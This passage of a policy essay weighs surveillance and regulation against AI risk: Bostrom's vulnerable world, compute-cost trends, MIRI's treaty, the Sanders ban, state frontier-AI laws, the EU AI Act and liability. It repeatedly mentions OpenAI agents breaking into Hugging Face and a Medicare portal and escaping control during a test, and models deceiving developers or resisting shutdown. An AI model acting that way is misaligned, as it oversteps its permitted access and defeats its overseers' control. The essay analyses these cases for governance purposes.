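| Type-2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | An institution that can make states cooperate |
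| Type-2b | A great many people each do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Agreement between states, and penalties after the fact |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, though only if everyone is cautious |

Only the Type-1 case directly supports mass surveillance. Bostrom counts a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible Type-2a case, because a leading developer might launch its system before it is safe for fear that a less careful rival will win. Watching ordinary citizens would do little to prevent this. He adds that better domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their own populations. Mass surveillance would not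 have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either. The argument for it therefore applies to misuse, but not to most of the danger from loss of control.

### Four remedies and the freedom tag

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world, one of which is to stop developing technology. He thinks a general halt is unrealistic and would do so much harm that it would itself be a catastrophe. But he favours slowing particularly dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which gains time even if somebody will eventually invent everything.

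Another remedy is to change people's motives so that fewer want to cause destruction. Bostrom doubts this would help much against Type-1 threats, because a sufficiently destructive technology needs only one willing user. The two remaining remedies are global governance strong enough to stop states from defecting on matters of survival, and extremely effective preventive policing. Stopping harmful acts before they happen requires watching people who have done nothing wrong.

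Bostrom illustrates what this could involve with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone would wear around the neck. The name is deliberately Orwellian. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where software classifies the wearer's hand movements and any objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the recording. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can conceal faces and names until an investigator needs them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

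Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes. But he assumes the $140 figure rather than deriving it from the price of equipment or labour. One officer for every 100 people, at $14,000 a year each, would use up the whole budget, so the figure is plausible only if software does nearly all the monitoring.

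### The argument step by step

Bostrom doesn't set out a list of premises, but a complete argument for building such a system would need at least these six:

1. Technology will at some point let individuals or small groups devastate civilisation.
2. Some people would do so, and no punishment would deter them.
3. Controls on information, materials and equipment, together with better defences, would not be enough to stop them.
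4. Surveillance of everyone would stop them.
5. Governments would have to build the surveillance before the danger became clear.
6. The surveillance would do less harm than the attacks it prevented.

If all six are true, governments should start building the system now, but Bostrom does not conclude this. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance because, he says, they are already well known, and he "offers no judgment" on whether the benefits outweigh them. He concludes that the hypothesis provides one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but that other reasons may outweigh it. He suggests that anyone who wanted to act on the hypothesis might start with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories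 and know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers.

The premise that individuals will become able to devastate civilisation is plausible but unproven, and it includes no date. It doesn't require destruction to be as easy as in the nuclear example. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people being able to make a biological agent in a year that could kill billions, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years after its discovery. If the same five people could make only one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. No one has shown that AI enables such a small group to make such a biological agent.

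It is much harder to deny that some people would want to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Certainly fewer people could also carry out a difficult plan without getting caught, but for some technologies one person would be enough.

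Milder controls would fail in Bostrom's nuclear example only because he chose ingredients that are in every home. He agrees that restricting materials and equipment works well against some threats. For instance, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. He claims only that milder measures can't protect civilisation against every possible black ball. Even if he is right, such measures might be enough against a particular danger from AI, especially if governments also protect the likely targets. At present the most capable AI models depend on specialised chips in large data centres, which are much harder to obtain than glass and batteries.

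Whether surveillance would work depends on how often it makes mistakes. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were planning mass murder, and the system wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would accuse 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom guesses that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up 100 innocent people for every plotter. Even to meet that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse no more than one innocent person in 10,000 each year.

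The plotters it missed would be a bigger problem. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because he assumes a new weapon might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, with each order of magnitude about equally likely. He uses this estimate to argue against relying on better motives, but it applies equally to surveillance, since stopping half of all attackers has the same effect as halving their number. Stopping nine in ten is a little over three halvings, which would cut the risk by about 17% to 33%. If each halving cuts the risk by only 5%, the system would have to stop 999 in every 1,000 attackers to cut it by half. This is why Bostrom asks for *extremely* effective policing. A system that good could also catch almost anyone planning to resist the government.

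The surveillance would also have to be this effective in every country. If one attacker in one country could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even a single state to refuse it. He compares a state that refused because it valued personal freedom or privacy too highly to a failed state that shelters terrorists. A person who opposed the surveillance therefore could not escape it by moving abroad.

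The premise about timing depends on how suddenly a danger might appear. Bostrom imagines that a laboratory publishes a result, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. A government would have hours or days to respond, but building the surveillance system would take many years. So he suggests that governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused.

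AI is likely to give more warning than this. A dangerous capability will probably appear first in a frontier model, which its developer can test before release. For some time afterwards, only a few companies will be able to produce it. That period could end suddenly if a thief stole the weights or the developer published them. Otherwise, its length depends mainly on how quickly training becomes cheaper.

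### How falling costs could widen control

Researchers keep finding ways to train models to a given level of ability with less computation, a trend they call algorithmic progress. Controls on large data centres may therefore stop working, even if they work now.

Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 7,900 chip-years on the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, assuming each chip performs 1.26 × 10²² FLOP a year, or about 400 trillion a second. That could mean 7,900 chips running for a year or 95,000 for a month. If efficiency improves threefold every year, the same capability will require 1/243 as much computing after five years, or about 33 chip-years. If it improves sixfold every year, the requirement will fall to 1/7,776, or about one chip-year. To prevent such training, a government would then have to know what people were doing with single machines, some of them in homes.

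The threefold rate is a common estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at this rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. It concludes that the amount of computing under supervision must grow or be large from the start. It also estimates that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of training a model with a given capability about 900-fold in five years, for example from $100 million to about $110,000. The sixfold rate is more speculative, but progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

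Past measurements of how fast computing requirements fall differ widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a faster rate for image classification, a halving every nine months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a halving time of roughly eight months. Applying each rate to the same 10²⁶ FLOP model gives the following results.

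| Rate of progress | Basis | Chip-years needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 16 months | Image recognition, Hernandez and Brown | 590 |
| Halving every 9 months | Image classification, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* | 78 |
| Halving every 8 months | Language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 44 |
| Threefold a year | Rounded estimate, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 33 |
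| Sixfold a year | Assumed acceleration | 1 |

A government could probably still notice somebody assembling 590 of these chips, but would have much more trouble noticing a single chip. The uncertainty may also be wider than the table shows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses its own scale of capability to compare models trained with similar amounts of computing at different dates. Its estimates of yearly improvement vary sixteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with a median of about 0.4.

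There is also evidence that small developers benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that it could be only 20-fold for very small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the improvement appears only at large scale, the compute requirement may stop falling so quickly before a single machine can meet it. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because one H100 running for a year performs over a million times more operations than those small runs. The paper also attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change in network design. Progress may therefore come in rare jumps, and a smooth five-year forecast could be far too high or far too low.

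Even if training becomes cheap, someone with one chip would still need suitable data and considerable skill. The calculation also assumes a fixed level of capability. In five years, defenders will have better models than the one the attacker is trying to reproduce, and they may have repaired the software flaws it could exploit. This is less reassuring for biological weapons, because making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a program.

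The falling cost of training is still the best argument for intrusive control, because milder measures that work today could stop working as training gets cheaper. But this argument doesn't show that they will stop working within any particular period.

### The strictest current proposals

Some people want to act before training advanced AI becomes cheap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has long argued that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, could cause human extinction. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training until development can continue safely.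 Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the agreement concerns verification. Inspectors would need to know where large numbers of chips are and what their owners use them for, although some ways of checking chips need not reveal everything their owners compute.

The treaty would also stop dangerous research, meaning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A limit on training compute loses its effect if researchers keep making training more efficient. However, research can make verification harder without being dangerous in itself. Suppose a programmer finds a way for hobbyists to train large models by pooling thousands of home computers. The treaty might prohibit her work, because the same method would help someone train a forbidden model without a data centre. In the United States, a ban on publishing it would raise the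 same free-speech questions as the old export rules on encryption.

The treaty would be much less restrictive for people who only use AI. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current, safe applications and do not propose monitoring everyone. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

The strictest proposal in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, or about 790 chip-years on the assumptions above. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence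 was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, anyone who violated or tried to circumvent the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the summary compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

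With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence is important. The definition in the summary from early September included any system that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that some existing models qualified. The bill as introduced is narrower, covering systems that surpass human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. But a developer can't always know in advance what a model will be able to do, so even under the narrower definition she might not know whether she was about to commit a crime.

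More efficient training would affect the bill's two main prohibitions differently. The pause has a fixed compute threshold, so developers could build increasingly capable systems without crossing it. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, a training run just below 10²⁵ operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁷ today. The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, however little computing went into it, and it applies to individuals as well as companies. If one machine were ever enough to train a superintelligence, the department could enforce the ban only by finding out what people were doing with their own computers. The summary contains no proposal for such monitoring, but a government that took the ban seriously would come under pressure to do it.

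The pause could also last much longer than its supporters intend. An administration could prolong it by leaving posts in the department vacant. That would give officials the kind of power Pettit objects to, though a deadline in the statute would remove much of that power.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes its chances in the Republican-controlled Congress as poor and notes that President Trump has resisted greater oversight. The bill has some support inside the industry, including from a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and an engineer at Google DeepMind. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office has pointed out that major AI companies said they would halt or pause development if it outran their safeguards.

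### The danger of permanent authoritarian rule

The main objection to powers on this scale is that a government could use them to make itself impossible to remove. The economist Bryan Caplan made this case in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a 2008 essay in a book Bostrom co-edited. Caplan argued that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended partly because dictators died and less committed leaders succeeded them, and partly because people could see that freer countries were richer. He feared that new technology would help a regime keep control from one leader to the next, and that a world government would leave no freer country for comparison.

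Bostrom's remedies have a serious problem, because surveillance that catches terrorists can also catch dissidents, and a global institution that makes states cooperate can leave those dissidents nowhere to flee. Bostrom admits that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government in the hands of a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Such an authoritarian regime might last for centuries, so its victims would include people not yet born. The harm from surveillance therefore can't be treated as a fixed amount, like the $140 cost of a tag.

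Building the surveillance system creates a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on, as Bostrom accepts. He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that an "architecture of surveillance" would be difficult to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people took it over.

He makes three replies. Designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used the system, and could let each official see only what she needed. Building the system carefully in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely, by preempting a worse system that frightened people would otherwise build in a crisis. And even if the system did increase the risk of totalitarianism, protection against mass destruction might be worth the added risk.

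The safeguards would help against a dishonest official, but less against a government that controlled all the independent bodies. The reply about calm times is stronger, because governments do tend to take more power in emergencies. But it works only if the crisis would have come anyway and the careful system survived it. Frightened legislators might instead remove the safeguards and keep the cameras, which would give them a surveillance system several years sooner than if they had started from nothing. The last reply depends on how likely an attack is without surveillance and how likely tyranny is with it, and nobody knows either probability.

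The reply about calm times faces fewer of these difficulties when it is used to defend early limits on a few companies. If governments restrict dangerous development while it still takes thousands of chips, they may never face a crisis in which voters demand cameras in every home. Even a five-year delay could be valuable if people used it to strengthen hospitals and power grids. Rules on companies also leave a future tyrant less to use. An agency that inspects ten developers has test results and security reports, but no recordings of citizens. A later government that wanted to watch everybody would have to build most of the system from scratch, in public view.

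The rules may not stay confined to ten developers. As training gets cheaper, officials could lower the compute threshold a little each year, until rules designed for data centres covered universities, small businesses and finally people at home. Each change would look minor. A legislature can make this harder by requiring a new vote for every extension, alongside other legal checks on emergency powers. An extension may someday be necessary, but officials would at least have to show that the cheaper models were dangerous and that nothing milder would work.

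## Duties on large developers instead of users

The American states that have passed laws to prevent AI catastrophes put duties on the companies that build frontier models, not on their users. These companies must publish how they check their models for dangerous abilities, but users don't have to register or explain themselves. This approach protects users' freedom only if the duties apply to the companies that could cause a catastrophe, and if those companies don't meet them mainly by monitoring their customers.

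### Regulating uses, models or companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare rules based on how people use AI, rules based on a model's properties, and rules based on the company that develops it. Rules on uses can reach almost everybody, although they may sound milder than rules on developers. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or other services. The bill also covered the small choices that lead up to such decisions. An employer might have needed an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement, or for drafting the job description with a chatbot.

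Rules on how people use AI also miss dangers that arise during training. If a model has acquired a tendency to deceive people, its users can't remove that tendency and probably won't notice it, since they may be the people being deceived.

Rules on models avoid burdening users, but they need a way to identify the dangerous models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and an amendment added the condition that this computing cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is an increasingly poor sign of danger. OpenAI's o1, for example, improves its answers by computing for longer before it replies. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

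It is also hard to decide what counts as training compute. Developers use other models to generate training data, restart runs that fail, and try techniques that turn out to be useless. If states count the compute for these differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold and regulators to search their training records, but neither would make anyone safer.

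A legislature could instead define dangerous models by what they can do. But a developer whose tests found a dangerous ability would bring itself under the law, so the easiest way to avoid regulation would be not to test. Some dangers also don't depend on any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to catch such mistakes. It might also combine a skilled agent that lacks information about pathogens with a weaker model that can supply it.

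Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore favour entity-based regulation, in which a company's size or activity triggers the duties. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, which American law regulates partly by size, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and expect the list of firms to change much more slowly than the models. A regulator would also not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. It could ask each company to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found, and to disclose major decisions that would substantially increase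 the risk.

A developer could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers the trick would be easy to spot. Spending can also be hard to classify, since an engineer at a search company may work on a language model in the morning and on advertising in the afternoon. But this matters much less than the uncertainty about training compute, because a company that spends $10 billion can't plausibly claim to have spent less than $1 billion.

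Their proposal specifies who would have duties but not what the duties would be. They mention options ranging from publishing safety information to the licences and continuous inspections used in the nuclear industry. The choice matters a great deal for freedom because, if officials could refuse a company permission to operate, everyone who relied on its models would depend on those officials' goodwill.

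### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

So far, the states have chosen some of the milder options. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly then passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

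All three laws place their main duties only on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a *large* one also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. New York first defined large developers by computing, but an amendment replaced this with revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

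| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
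| Independent audit | Not required by this law | Not required | Every year | No annual audit; outside evaluation in some cases under the code |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main duty of large developers is to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company manages catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company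 tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights, and decides whether a model is safe enough to use.

The company must then follow its own framework, but it also decides what the framework contains. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so a company can comply easily by promising very little.

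California and Illinois also require large developers to send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could be more useful than anything a company publishes when it releases a model, because models can cause harm during internal use, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

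Whistleblower protection is a good way to learn about such problems without searching anyone, and it gives employees more freedom to speak. California forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and inform directors every quarter, except any director accused in the report. Illinois has similar rules and also lets these employees use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. But the Illinois rules protect only staff who work on the risk of serious incidents, so engineers on other teams have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Connecticut now protects employees of large frontier developers too, according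 to the National Law Review, although it has no comparable law on safety frameworks.

Only Illinois requires annual independent audits, a difference that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant. The company must give the auditor unredacted access to all the documents it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

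The audit is also narrow, since the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework but need not decide whether the framework is any good. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal system that would go further. Frameworks would have to meet federal standards, government examiners would inspect the companies, and the government would eventually assign a private verifier for each type of risk.

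### How many companies and people the laws affect

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so it is hard to say exactly how many companies each state law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure of five to ten American firms is a reasonable estimate for all three laws, since their thresholds are the same. Twelve companies worldwide published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, so the number of large developers is unlikely to be much higher, even counting foreign firms. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that register, which should replace these estimates with an actual count.

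A few more companies may pass the compute threshold without having $500 million in revenue. On the assumptions used earlier, training with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million to rent at $2 an hour. A start-up with rich investors could afford that before it had sold anything. It would have to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but in California and Illinois it would not need a safety framework. In Illinois, the fines for failing to report also apply only to large developers. A spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would cover such a company once it spent $1 billion, however little it earned.

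These laws mostly do not cover hobbyists who alter open-weight models. California counts someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold themselves. The wording in Illinois is less clear because it counts the original training run as well as later changes, but it would be strange to read it as covering a student who adjusts a published model on one machine. New York exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

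None of the three laws requires a company to identify its customers or read their conversations. But if a company promises in its framework to screen every conversation for signs of a biological attack, it could face a fine for failing to do so. Users would face screening that no law had ordered, as with Anthropic's classifiers. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring frameworks to explain what information the safeguards collect about users and why a milder safeguard wouldn't work.

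Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a similar rule in New York. The Illinois requirement resembles a licence, except that the agency has no general power to refuse a company that files a truthful statement and pays. It slightly restricts companies' freedom in Berlin's sense and gives officials hardly any of the arbitrary power that worries Pettit.

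### The European Union's wider duties

The EU's AI Act covers many more developers. Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must normally keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

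The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and has no revenue test. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. This definition is much vaguer than a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it gives the European Commission more room to object to what a model writes.

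Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that whistleblower protection is common in such frameworks, though New York's law is an exception.

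The penalties also differ widely. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The highest fine for a single violation in Illinois is $3 million, which such a company takes in about every hour and twenty minutes. The Illinois fine could still damage the company's reputation, but it won't by itself make an expensive safety measure worthwhile.

The EU can also change its rules more easily. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Commission may amend the thresholds itself, for instance when training becomes more efficient, while SB 53 requires only an annual review. The think tank wants Congress to have a federal body define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities, which would fit the risks better than a fixed threshold. But an agency that can change the definition can also extend its own powers to smaller developers, whereas in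 California the legislature would have to vote on such a change.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Published documents reveal only what a company chooses to write down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, where they could watch the work as it happened. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it.

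Bank supervisors have long kept resident examiners at the largest American banks. An examiner can see a bank's confidential records without publishing them, and customers hardly notice she is there. An evaluator at an AI company could similarly inspect unreleased models, security alarms and the written reasoning of agents in tests. She would not need to see customers' conversations, but the company would have to keep them out of the records she can search.

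In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a test run despite an alarm about its agents. An outsider with access to the same alarm could have disagreed and might have made a difference, but only if she also had permission to tell somebody outside the company or the power to stop the test.

It is unclear whether either company has let evaluators in under these pledges yet, or what the evaluators will be allowed to see. The closest thing to a trial was Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the break-in, which took place before the pledges and within limits that OpenAI set. A permanent evaluator working on those terms would learn more than the public does now, but the company could still withhold whatever embarrassed it most. The voluntary White House accord that followed later in September also provides for outside auditors but gives nobody a legal right of access.

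### Does disclosure work?

There is little direct evidence yet, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and the other two start later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should begin with mandatory transparency because detailed rules would fall behind the technology. In passing SB 53, the California Legislature found that leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This finding is a good reason to require disclosure, but it doesn't show that disclosure makes companies safer.

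Anthropic had promised to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. SB 53 would not have prevented this even if the pledge had been part of a framework published under the law, because a company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public would have learned that the safeguard was gone, which is valuable, but could not have made Anthropic keep it.

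The rules on incidents have bigger gaps. In California, a company must report a theft of weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It must report other incidents only if they cause catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm. One could argue that the agents' escape met the deception rule, or that they exploited a software flaw and deceived nobody. California law may therefore not have required a report of one of the most serious known cases of AI agents acting against their developer's intentions.

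Even if it was, the 15 days would have started only when OpenAI discovered its own involvement on 20 July, and ended on 4 August. With a 72-hour limit, the report would have been due on 23 July, by which time Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. A reporting deadline can make a company act faster once it knows what has happened, but it doesn't help when the company hasn't noticed, and it creates a small incentive not to look.

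OpenAI also delayed telling Australia about the breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The delay exposes another problem with the state laws, which require developers to inform state officials, or another appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger, but not the owner of the attacked system. Officials may pass reports to the federal government, but the laws set no deadline for this. A health service needs to know quickly so it can change its passwords and warn patients. Requiring developers to tell the victim as soon as they have good reason to believe their models were involved would fill this gap without collecting any information about users.

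### Is compulsory disclosure compelled speech?

In the United States, free-speech law limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Courts are more tolerant of laws that make a business give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its products, such as a calorie count, than of laws that make it express an opinion. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled for the social media company X against a California law that required it to report how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably compelled speech about controversial subjects and applied strict scrutiny.

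Most of what SB 53 requires looks safer than that. A model's release date and the number of days since a serious incident are facts. A safety framework is closer to opinion, because the company must explain which risks it considers catastrophic and how worried it is about them. But the framework describes how the company tests its own product, and whether a model can help make a nerve agent is a less political question than what counts as hate speech. If a court applied strict scrutiny, it might ask why the company couldn't give the information to officials in confidence. That would favor quarterly summaries and embedded evaluators over public reports, but the public would then be less able to check on the officials.

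No court has settled the question. Elon Musk's xAI challenged Colorado's broader AI law in April 2026, partly on free-speech grounds. The National Law Review reports that the two sides agreed to suspend enforcement and that Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one a few weeks later.

Disclosure does avoid another legal problem. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of possible legal challenges to AI rules, warns that requiring companies to get approval may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes something away. A company that only has to disclose information doesn't need approval.

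### Incumbents and developers below the threshold

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard. According to the Daily Herald, concerns from Anthropic and others led Illinois legislators to amend the audit rules, and the legislators also postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The companies' involvement is a reason for suspicion. But the laws put almost all their costs on the largest companies, so the usual explanation, that large companies welcome regulation because they can afford it and their rivals can't, doesn't fit very well. A more likely danger is that these companies will keep the rules weak. They could also gain an advantage later if the state made small developers follow rules that the large ones had helped write.

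A high threshold protects small developers by exempting them, but this exemption is also the main weakness of the approach. Cheaper training will eventually let companies below the threshold build models as capable as today's frontier models. The California Legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that such models may come to pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be needed. For now, California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

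Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they don't have a very good answer to this. A separate set of duties might cover companies behind the frontier if only a few of them made dangerous models. But if thousands of people could run such models, governments might turn to strict rules on using and possessing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think those rules would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They prefer heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. They expect the best defences to depend on frontier models, so the companies that build those models would still need supervision.

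## Liability, insurance and private oversight bodies

The state laws on frontier AI require developers to publish safety frameworks before anything has gone wrong, while liability applies afterwards. A developer may train and release what it likes without permission, but a court can make it compensate anyone its model harms. Liability appeals to people who distrust regulators, and it fits Mill's harm principle more closely than most AI rules do, because the state acts only once somebody has suffered harm.

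Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants liability to be the centre of AI policy. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of advanced AI, while strangers who had no choice bear most of the risk. Making developers pay for the harm would give them a reason to prevent it.

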